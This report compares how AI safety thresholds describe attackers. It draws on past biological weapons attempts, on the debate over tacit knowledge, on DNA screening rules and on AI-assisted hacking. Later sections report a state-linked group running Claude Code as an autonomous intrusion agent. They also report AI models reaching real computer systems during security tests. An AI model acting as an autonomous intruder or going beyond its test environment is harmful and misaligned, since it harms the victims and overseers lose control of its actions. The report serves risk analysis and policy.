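| Prior domain knowledge | None; understands concepts and follows protocols; can plan an approach; works and troubleshoots independently; has intuitive mastery |
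| Organisational capacity | One to four people doing everything; up to 12 with an informal leader; up to 30 with set roles; up to 100 under central command; more, with institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources; restricted or institutional access; own purpose-built facilities; large, sustained facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
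| Time horizon | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

The form records both knowledge, as the older biosecurity scales do, and people, money and time, as RAND's older ladder does. Its infrastructure levels distinguish someone with a university laboratory pass from someone without one. Skill with AI has its own row, so an excellent biologist who has only used a chatbot gets a different description from one who can retrain a model. Like RAND's ladder, the form leaves out intent.

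The evidence for the levels is uneven. For money, Zhang relied mainly on an analysis of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Adjusted the same way, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000. Zhang calls the top level, above $10 million, preliminary because so few attackers have spent that much.

Zhang used two sources to estimate how much time attackers take. Of 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about half took 95 days or less to plan. Hackers stayed inside a network for a median of 14 days in 2025 before someone noticed. Zhang treats these figures only as rough guides because the first measures preparation and the second measures the attack itself.

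Zhang's form also makes few distinctions among the best-resourced attackers. RAND's OC4 and OC5 operations both belong to its highest time level, and a programme with $20 million gets the same financial level as one with $1 billion. The form therefore suits lone actors and small groups better than states.

### One researcher in several schemes

Zhang illustrates the form with an invented "radicalized graduate researcher", who has graduate training in microbiology, works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and has pursued the goal for several months. The researcher has little money and little experience of AI beyond ordinary chatbots. Zhang codes this person as S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4, where each letter is an attribute and each number a level. S2 is a slight mismatch, because that level is for people who run their own copy of a model, and the description fits S1 better.

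The researcher would probably be at OC1 on RAND's scale because they have less than $1,000 and no particular skill in computer security. Their months of preparation are typical of OC3, but an OC3 attacker has more people, money and skill. RAND's scale was built for cyberattacks, so scientific training barely affects the rating, and the laboratory pass would matter only if the university itself were the target.

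The researcher falls between Anthropic's categories, knowing more biology than the science graduate in CB-1 but lacking the money and colleagues of the team in CB-2. One could read CB-1 as a minimum, since help good enough for a general science graduate would presumably also help a microbiologist. But a model whose advice is useful only to people with laboratory training could help this researcher substantially without passing either threshold.

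Microsoft defines an expert as someone with doctorate-level education and a medium-skilled person as someone with a general science education. A model that gives meaningful help with a known threat to a researcher who has finished a doctorate is rated Medium under these definitions. If the researcher hasn't finished, the rating is arguably High, although the person and the help are almost the same. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by grading attackers on resources alone. A researcher with few resources counts as low-resourced with or without a doctorate, but so does someone with equally few resources who has never studied biology.

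These differences affect test results. Anthropic could find that a model gives little help to science undergraduates while Microsoft finds that the same model gives considerable help to people with doctorates, and both could be right. Neither result would be strong evidence of how much the model helps the graduate researcher. Zhang suggests testing for this attacker with doctoral or postdoctoral participants and long planning tasks, because the researcher already has the knowledge a quiz would measure.

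Developers also use different baselines. In the wording the Forum collected, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever research and tools are publicly available. Suppose 12% of novices succeed at a task with a new model, 10% with other current tools, 6% with the tools of 2023 and 3% with those of 2021 (invented figures). The new model doubles the success rate by Anthropic's baseline, quadruples it by OpenAI's and raises it by a fifth by Amazon's. The Forum says a fixed year avoids a problem with moving baselines, which can make each new model look harmless while the total danger grows. It also thinks a fixed year may become too rigid over time.

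### Coarse or fine categories

The main argument for coarse categories is that companies have to make decisions based on thresholds. Zhang's form allows 12,500 combinations of levels, and no company could attach a separate set of safeguards to each. A company can answer a question like "Could this model significantly help someone with a science degree?" before a release date, and outsiders can remember it. Anthropic adds that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Exact categories would also suggest more precision than the evidence supports, particularly the evidence about states.

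Developers also have reason to be cautious about what they publish, because a detailed account of which attackers gain from which kind of help could be useful to those attackers. Zhang accepts that developers would have to withhold some information about their tests. This is a better argument for keeping test results vague than for keeping descriptions of attackers vague, since a description such as "one person, graduate training, under $1,000, up to six months" lists resources without explaining how to carry out an attack.

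Finer categories help most with people whose resources are uneven. Zhang compares the graduate researcher with a five-person criminal hacking group that has money and technical skill but knows little about its targets. A policy might call both "moderately capable", but a test designed for one could miss the danger from the other, because the researcher would mainly want help with planning and the hackers would mainly want help filling gaps in their knowledge.

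Zhang also expects a common form to make results from different companies comparable, and cites ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct as a warning. Scores from six rating agencies correlate at only 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in what the agencies chose to rate account for 38% of the divergence, so agreeing on a list of attributes would remove a sizeable part of the disagreement, but less than half. Companies using the same form would still differ in how they recruited participants and scored their work.

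A company can keep two simple thresholds and still state exactly whom each test was meant to represent. Zhang proposes roughly this arrangement, in which developers would put full attacker profiles in their safety policies, explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched them, and submit both to an outside auditor. The auditor would keep a public register of which kinds of attacker the tests had covered. Researchers in economics similarly register the design of a trial before they know its results, which makes it harder to redefine the question afterwards. For Anthropic's higher threshold, a register would have shown whether the tests of each model since 2025 were built around a state programme, an expert-backed team or a team missing one specialist.

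## What has held back people, groups and states that sought biological weapons?

Company thresholds rest on an assumption about why weak attackers fail, and the most direct way to check it is to look at past attempts to obtain biological weapons. Five attempts are well documented in public sources, and together they cover every actor class. Righetti collected the budget estimates for Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. The estimate for Aum includes its chemical weapons.

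| Attempt | People | Money | Duration | Outcome | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee commune, Oregon | A few leaders of a community of about 7,000 | The commune's ordinary funds | About six weeks in 1984 | At least 751 people ill, nobody killed | Few obstacles to so modest an attack |
| Anthrax letters, United States | One, according to the FBI | No special budget | Weeks in autumn 2001 | Five killed, 17 ill | Skill and access, which the job supplied |
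| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | About a dozen leaders, among some 10,000 members | About $60 million | Early 1990s, with a long break | No known human harm from biological weapons | Suitable material, practical skill and management |
| Iraq | A state staff, small by Soviet standards | About $80 million | Mid-1980s to 1991 | Weapons made but not used | Secrecy that slowed learning, then inspections |
| Soviet Union | Tens of thousands, at some 55 sites | About $35 billion | 65 years | Large-scale production, no confirmed use in war | Moving skill from one site to another |

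The cult Aum Shinrikyo spent $60 million on unconventional weapons but hurt nobody with the biological ones. The other two attempts by people outside government did hurt people and cost very little. This is partly because Aum wanted to kill on a huge scale, while the other attackers attempted something much easier.

### Two attacks that harmed people

In the autumn of 1984, at least 751 people fell ill after eating at restaurants in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, according to *Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* (1997). Forty-five of them went to hospital, and nobody died. The attackers were leaders of the Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru who had built their own town in the same county. They hoped to keep enough local voters at home for their own candidates to win the county election, but the plan failed.

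The attack needed no money, skill or coordination beyond what the commune already had. The commune had its own medical staff and laboratory, and its leaders wanted people to be ill for a few days. A threshold based on mass death would exclude this attack, although it made more people ill than any other bioterrorist attack in American history. Public health investigators at first concluded that the outbreak was not deliberate, and police later established that it was.

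The anthrax letters of 2001 went to news organisations and the US Congress. The FBI's task force had 25 to 30 investigators working on the case full time and interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses. In 2010 the Justice Department announced its conclusion that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had denied involvement and died in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing an indictment, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *FBI closes book on 2001 anthrax killings*, so the case never went to trial.

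The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review its laboratory evidence. *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (National Academies, 2011) accepted that spores in the letters shared several genetic features with those in a flask at Ivins's institute. It also found that the FBI had not fully explored other explanations for the similarity, and that the FBI's data did not rule out other sources. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the review committee's chair called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". The committee took no position on anyone's guilt. The Justice Department replied that it had relied on the investigation as a whole, not on science alone.

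If the FBI is right, the attacker was a lone actor who faced almost none of the usual shortages. Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines, and the institute supplied the materials, the equipment and a legitimate reason to use them. Ivins would strictly be a sub-expert on Ouagrham-Gormley's scale, because defensive research isn't weapons development. That lack of weapons experience mattered less here than access did, though a few letters also fall far short of the military weapons she studied. If the FBI is wrong, the case is not evidence about lone actors, since nobody would then know how many people were involved.

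### A rich cult that failed

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, drew on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the cult's chemical weapons because those had killed people, so apparently nobody had previously questioned the leaders about biology in any detail.

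Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had educated staff. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, notes that its head had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, and that another senior member was a medical doctor. But the head was not a microbiologist and had no practical feel for working with bacteria, which the cult had chosen to use. AI companies' policies would probably class the head as an expert or close to one, so a scale based on general scientific education would overrate Aum's ability to work with bacteria.

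The work was also interrupted. It began in 1990, after the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. That autumn, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police didn't know about the weapons, but the cult took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled its facilities. The cult resumed the work in 1992 and released material several times in 1993. Nobody outside the cult is known to have become ill, and members who accidentally exposed themselves didn't either.

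Bleek thinks Aum most likely failed because it never obtained a harmful form of either of the two agents it seriously pursued. He thinks several other obstacles would probably have stopped it anyway. Members would have struggled to grow the right material, would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and had only crude means of spreading it. He ranks obtaining an agent as the greatest hurdle and spreading it as an important second.

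The cult was also badly run. It went ahead with its first releases even though tests on mice had shown no effect, and its leaders were also interested in earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. Bleek thinks its failures owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, instead decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

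Aum's chemical programme is a useful comparison because it had the same leader, money and secrecy. It produced sarin, a nerve agent, and the cult used it to kill people on several occasions, including in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Danzig told reporters that with chemicals, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe", whereas bacteria require a hands-on feel (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The comparison is imperfect because different people ran the two programmes, and the cult may have put more effort into chemistry after disappointing results in biology. Even so, a shortage of money or determination can't explain why the chemical programme succeeded where the biological one failed.

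### What slowed the states

Aum spent about as much on biological weapons as some states did. South Africa spent about $30 million on its programme, Iraq about $80 million and the United States about $700 million, according to the estimates Righetti cites from Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War, while Aum spent a broadly similar sum and had no usable biological weapon. Iraq's budget doesn't reflect the protection it had as a state, which let it hire scientists, import equipment and put up buildings without explaining itself to the police.

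Secrecy also slows state programmes. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* notes that most covert programmes begin with little relevant expertise and then, to avoid detection, adopt management practices that hinder learning. Scientists who may not talk to other teams take longer to find out what those teams already know. Interruptions add to the delay. In Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum, the prospect of an inspection or a police visit led people to stop work, move equipment and sometimes destroy part of their stock.

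The Soviet programme had far more people and money than any other. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories working under the cover of civilian ministries. The standard history, by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, covers 65 years of the programme (*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012).

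Even with these resources, one Soviet site could not easily repeat another's work. The anthrax factory with the five-year delay, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was making a weapon designed in Russia. Ouagrham-Gormley reports that its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local conditions then took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a separate study of a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, concludes that a militarily useful weapon can't be reduced to "money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure".

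The factory eventually succeeded, so the lack of skill only delayed the Soviet state. A delay that long would usually make an individual fail. By Righetti's rule of thumb on perseverance, fewer than 2% of people who put in a month would still be working after five years. Righetti applies the rule only up to two years, so this figure is an extrapolation.

Stepnogorsk provides only limited evidence about novices. Its staff were professionals producing biological weapons in large quantities for military use, in a system that restricted what they could tell one another. A lone actor would start with less skill but might want much less material. The factory also had nothing like a chatbot, and written answers may not fill the same gaps that visiting colleagues filled.

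The Soviet record also shows that a programme's growth can depend on intent as well as on laboratories and budgets. According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, officials expanded the anthrax programme at least partly because they wrongly believed that the United States was secretly doing the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* adds that American disinformation in the late 1960s may have strengthened this belief.

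### How many people try, and how few succeed

W. Seth Carus, an American historian of biological weapons, compiled the best-known database of attempts, covering 1900 to 1998. A summary by A.T. Still University lists 25 non-state actors who showed significant interest in biological agents. Eight of them acquired or developed a biological weapon, five are commonly believed to have used one, and two caused significant harm. The success rates at these three stages were 32%, 63% and 40%, or 8% overall.

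The lowest pass rate is at the first stage, acquiring an agent, which agrees with Bleek's ranking of Aum's problems. But the percentages are very uncertain because there are so few cases. Two successes in 25 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 26%. The list also includes only cases that came to light. Criminals deliberately contaminated food with biological agents at least eight times between 1906 and 1970, and nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed. People who quietly gave up are probably the hardest to count, so the true rate of success among those who try may be lower than the list suggests.

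Later reviews reach similar conclusions. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* finds that few terrorists have considered biological agents, fewer have made a serious effort to develop them, and even fewer have tried to use them. It lists six commonly cited incidents. It considers a crude, small attack likely and a sophisticated one with mass deaths unlikely.

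Forecasters have often expected worse attacks than have occurred. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after Aum's attacks, senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti cites, experts put the chance of an attack with such weapons within five years at 50%, or about 13% a year. No biological attack by terrorists since then has killed more people than the 2001 letters.

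The world has gone about 25 years without a mass-casualty biological attack. If the chance of one were more than about 11% a year, a gap that long would happen less than one time in twenty. The record is therefore good evidence against forecasts that high, but poor evidence about smaller risks. Righetti puts the chance that a lone wolf causes an epidemic at about 0.15% a year at present, and at about 1% if AI gave strong help with both laboratory work and planning. The chance of 25 years without such an attack would be 96% at the lower figure and 78% at the higher one, so we can't use the record to distinguish between them.

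The record of state programmes is also incomplete. Western governments learned the full size of the Soviet programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. By then it had been violating an international treaty for nearly two decades. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that outsiders still don't know what has happened inside three Russian military sites. Lists of known state programmes therefore include only those that defectors, inspectors or military defeat exposed.

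People who find biology difficult can also choose another weapon, as Aum did. Analysts then see a failed biological programme, although the group went on to kill people. Righetti notes that the usual explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically hard and, partly for that reason, few people attempt it. If AI made the work look easier, more people could attempt it even if the true difficulty stayed the same.

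Most terrorists choose cheap methods. Zhang set funding levels using 40 European plots from *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015), which drew on court documents and press reports. The 40 cells behind those plots were the best documented of 110.

| Estimated cost of the plot | Number of cells |
|---|---|
| Stopped before any spending | 3 |
| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 4 |
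| $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| Impossible to estimate | 2 |

Three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. The figures leave out living expenses and training camps that larger organisations had paid for, and for plots that the police stopped, they include only what the cell had already spent. Carrying out every plan would therefore have cost somewhat more.

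Even a cheap plot could be more than its members could afford. Oftedal found explicit references to money troubles in nearly a third of the cases, including an intercepted call in which one plotter said, "the problem is we need more money". Righetti assumes that a lone biological attacker would need between $10,000 and $100,000. Only eight of these 40 cells are known to have spent at least $10,000, so a lack of money could well limit people like them, although it didn't limit Aum.

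Cells that paid for everything themselves carried out 53% of their planned attacks, against 21% for cells with some external support. Support from abroad may have exposed plotters to the police, because every transfer and phone call left a trace. But cells with outside money also tended to plan more expensive attacks, which probably had more ways to fail. Under either explanation, an attacker with more resources isn't always more dangerous.

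### Can the missing skill be put into words?

If tacit knowledge was the lasting barrier, AI matters mainly to the extent that it can supply that knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that it can. She notes that experts have predicted since the 1980s that some new technology would remove the need for skill, first genetic engineering, then DNA synthesis and gene editing. In her view, the main obstacles in actual programmes were building up skill, joining the stages of the work and adapting methods to a new place.

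Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological weapons. They accept that practical know-how matters but think that much of it can be broken down into separate abilities and described in words. If so, a language model could pass it on, and safety tests that treat tacit knowledge as a fixed barrier would underestimate how much models can help an attacker.

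Part of the dispute is about how to define tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND paper, traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote about local knowledge in markets, and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote about the craft of science. The RAND paper defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't easily articulate, so it stops being tacit once someone writes it down. Under this definition, a good enough writer, human or machine, can always lower the barrier. Ouagrham-Gormley calls the definition too narrow, because some skill is unconscious and some exists only in teams and organisations.

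Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011. Breivik had no scientific training, but he learned from the internet and built a working bomb alone, choosing between methods and solving unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey judge that this work was easily more complex than the laboratory handling of animal viruses. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and report that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

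The Breivik case is good evidence that one determined person without training can learn difficult practical work from written sources, which makes it harder to defend the general claim that only a trained scientist could do such work. Breivik didn't have AI, and an assistant that answered his questions might have helped him learn faster.

A bomb is a weak parallel for biology, however, because living material varies from batch to batch, can be overrun by contamination and dies if mishandled. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, even the American and Soviet programmes sometimes faced contamination they couldn't overcome, and some agents failed halfway through development. A beginner may not be able to tell that anything has gone wrong. Aum is an example of Danzig's contrast between following a recipe and having a feel for bacteria. It produced large quantities of material over several years, but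 its members still seem not to have understood why the material did nothing.

A bomb-maker has a weapon once the device works, but someone who has produced a biological agent still has several stages to complete before it is a weapon. This argument is strongest for the bulk weapons that states built. The historical record has very little evidence on whether a lone actor who wanted to start an epidemic would face the same obstacles, because nobody is known to have tried it seriously.

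Breivik's case also can't show how often people like him fail, because Brent and McKelvey chose a person who succeeded. Oftedal describes a cell from 2007 that looked better prepared. A junior doctor and an engineer enrolled in a doctoral programme planted two car bombs in London, but neither exploded. The next day they drove a car into Glasgow airport, where it caught fire but did not explode, and the only person to die was one of the attackers. The two men had more formal education than Breivik but less success, even though bomb-making is a field where written instructions should help most.

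Breivik advocated biological weapons in his writings, but Bleek reports that no evidence has emerged that he obtained an agent or could have produced one. He may never have tried. Either way, he can't serve as an example of a self-taught person acquiring biological skill.

The conversations with AI models are more direct evidence, but they test only the model's answers. Ouagrham-Gormley expects beginners to fail at using such answers. Laboratory trials can measure that ability directly by having novices attempt harmless versions of the work with and without AI.

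Ouagrham-Gormley accepts part of the RAND argument, that some tacit knowledge becomes explicit when scientists work side by side and talk. Visiting scientists closed the gaps at Stepnogorsk this way. It is unclear whether a chatbot is more like a visiting colleague or the protocols the factory already had. A model can answer follow-up questions, as a colleague does, but a colleague in the room also notices mistakes that the other person wouldn't think to mention.

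Both sides want better measurement but differ on what to do in the meantime. Ouagrham-Gormley wants bodies such as the National Academies to observe how scientists actually use AI, and she opposes regulation based on worst cases. Brent and McKelvey want tests that cover everything an attacker would need to do, and think broader interventions may still be necessary. The historical evidence favours Ouagrham-Gormley on teams and large weapons programmes, but there is much less of it on lone, self-taught actors, who are the subject of the RAND paper.

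### How law makes materials scarce

Because knowledge is hard to control, governments restrict access to materials. In the United States, a laboratory must register to hold officially listed pathogens or toxins, and staff who handle them must pass an FBI security check. Congress restricted transfers of these materials in 1996 and extended the rules to possession after the 2001 anthrax letters. A 2004 United Nations Security Council resolution obliges every country to keep such materials away from non-state actors, and many countries coordinate their export controls.

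Controls of this kind can work even when nobody is caught. Bleek writes that Aum avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace an attack back to a purchase. It turned to other sources and probably ended up with harmless material. A high price could not have deterred the cult in this way, because it had plenty of money.

Export controls affect states in a similar way. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a covert programme has to buy equipment from scattered suppliers, and that the parts often fit badly together or don't suit the task. Its scientists then have to do extra experiments, which take time and expose the gaps in their knowledge.

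Laboratories can now also order DNA made to a specified sequence, so restricting access to listed organisms is no longer enough. Many DNA suppliers therefore check who the customer is and compare orders with the sequences of controlled pathogens, though this is mostly voluntary. Righetti rates acquiring materials as a "medium" barrier for lone actors and laboratory skill as a "hard" one, and reports that experts agree more about materials than about skill. Bleek, by contrast, considers getting the agent Aum's greatest hurdle. The cult worked before such DNA orders were routine, which may explain some of the difference.

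The rules on DNA orders were changing at the start of 2026. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025, an executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but no new version appeared by the deadline. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening in the European Union if the European Parliament and member states approve it.

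Legal controls on materials restrict outsiders much more than insiders. An approved scientist has already passed the checks, so if the FBI is right that one sent the 2001 anthrax letters, rules on possession would have done little to prevent the attack. Rules for customers also do little to limit a state with its own laboratories. The main legal limit on states is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for most of the following two decades. Ouagrham-Gormley wants on-site inspections added to the treaty, because even a visit that finds nothing can force a covert programme to stop work and move its equipment.

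## Has AI closed the gap between lone hackers and states?

Hackers need no pathogens, laboratories or licences, so controls on biological materials don't limit them. Individuals and tiny groups caused wide disruption well before AI could help them. In 2016, three young men in the United States built Mirai, a program that took control of hundreds of thousands of poorly protected household devices, such as cameras and routers, and used them to flood websites with traffic. One of the three then published the code. That October, attackers used a copy to block many people in North America and Europe from Twitter, Netflix and dozens of other sites for hours.

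Labour didn't limit Mirai's users, because one program did the same simple job on every device, but they lacked precision. The method worked only on unsecured devices, and it could interrupt a service but not break into a defended organisation and change something there.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. Outside estimates put the core programming team at five to ten people working for about six months, which a well-funded gang could match. But the attack also required detailed knowledge of the equipment in a secret plant, a way to get the program inside, and similar machines to test it on, which a gang could not easily have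 obtained.

The two cases suggest that more skilled labour, which is what AI mainly offers a hacker, would help more with some attacks than with others. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, distinguish three kinds of help. Volume uplift lets an attacker launch more attacks, efficacy uplift makes each attack more likely to succeed, and target uplift lets the attacker go after larger, more valuable and better defended victims. A lone hacker could gain a great deal of volume and efficacy uplift and still be far from able to attack a target like Natanz.

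### The NCSC's forecasts

In January 2024 the NCSC estimated how much AI would help each of its three classes of attacker over the following two years. Its scale has four levels, which are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime groups | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
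|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Making malicious software | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network after the break-in | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC expected the least-skilled class to gain most in the early stages of an attack and nothing in the fourth. In a chain model, that pattern produces many more stolen accounts but few deeper intrusions, and the NCSC did expect novices to compromise more devices and accounts. It thought more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025, and assumed that AI would make no transformative breakthrough in the period it assessed.

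The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, kept this ranking of the classes. The NCSC expected only highly capable states to get the full potential of AI in the near term, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. Novices would still gain from a low base. The main change was in the stage of an attack where AI mattered most, which moved from deception in the 2024 assessment to the discovery and exploitation of software flaws in 2025. The NCSC also noted that the time between the announcement of a flaw and its first use by attackers had shrunk to days.

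In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC also judged it "unlikely" that advanced attacks would be fully automated from start to finish before 2027, because skilled people would have to stay involved. The NCSC uses "unlikely" to mean a chance of roughly 25% to 35%.

### A state-linked group goes first

Six months later, in November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the group built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that the agent itself carried out the stages of the attack, from researching the target to taking the data, and decided along the way what to collect.

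A state-linked group was the first to show an advanced use, as the NCSC had forecast. The NCSC's reasoning looks weaker, however. It expected states to lead because they held the data needed to train good models, but this group did not train a model. It combined a commercial product with free security-testing tools, neither of which restricted the method to states.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found that the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download software frameworks that reproduce much of it. So the lead, which the NCSC had expected to depend on scarce data, lasted less than a year.

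The forecast about full automation has held up better, at least as the NCSC worded it. In the cases Anthropic has published, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material. Other break-ins have had no human attacker. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, so these incidents were automated but mostly not advanced.

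However, the gap between "automated" and "advanced" is shrinking quickly. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability". An exercise has no police or staff who might notice something odd, but the result removes one of the main reasons to think that only a person could do the difficult parts.

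### Eight hundred and thirty-two banned accounts

Single campaigns show what is possible but not how common it is. Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's use of Claude to techniques in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE, and recorded 13,873 observations.

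They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. A chain model would multiply the components, but adding them keeps an account visible even if one is close to zero, as when a person with no clear bad intent accidentally makes a working attack tool. The researchers stress that the score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

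Most of the activity took place before any break-in. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools, nearly all of them for malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network. The low figure for network movement is consistent with the NCSC's 2024 table, in which the agency expected AI to give little or no help with that step. But those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 across all accounts, and no other technique distinguished high-risk accounts as clearly.

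The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Low- and medium-skilled people increasingly asked for help during live intrusions, as a much smaller high-risk group had done before. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without becoming more skilled.

The jump from 33% to 56% could come from a modest shift in scores, because both figures are the share of accounts above a threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an average rise of about 6 points would be enough. The figures also cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. The share would rise if Anthropic got better at spotting serious attackers, which the researchers accept may have contributed, or if casual attackers moved to another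 company's model.

In the same study, an attacker's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score and accounted for about 8% of its variation. The number of techniques an attacker used predicted risk equally poorly. The November 2025 group used 30 techniques and had the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

A cautious reading is that skill now tells an investigator little about which accounts get the most help from a model. Concluding that AI has made skill nearly irrelevant would go further, because the remaining score measures that help and the harm it might do, not whether the attack worked. The study also covers only people whom Anthropic had banned and whose activities it could describe, so the least active users are probably missing. Studying a narrower range of people tends to weaken any correlation.

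### One person with forty-two targets

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table covers the five campaigns most relevant to actor classes.

| Attacker | People | Reach | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivist | One French speaker | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | Exposing people linked to a political movement |
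| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Separate operators with their own tools | Data from about 200 customers of one software supplier | Extortion and resale |
| Chinese-speaking team, probably in Changsha | Several, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Espionage and finding software flaws |
| Operator linked to Russian state espionage | At least one | More than 20 organisations targeted | Ukrainian and European governments, drone technology |
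| Russian-speaking criminal actor | Not stated | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Data to sell, and access to an unreleased AI model |

The hacktivist's campaign, which Anthropic emphasises was the work of one person, is the best evidence about lone actors. In the spring of 2026, the hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The stolen data included donor records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined it with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and published a search engine in which anyone could look up people affiliated with the movement by name.

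Money was not an obstacle either. The hacktivist ran the month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, so other companies paid for the AI. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates did the same with keys they found while robbing their victims.

Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between individuals and well-resourced state operations, and that the main difference between them is now intent. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* makes the claim more strongly. Much of it seems right. Attacking dozens of organisations with custom tools and sorting large volumes of stolen data used to require a team, but single operators ran these campaigns.

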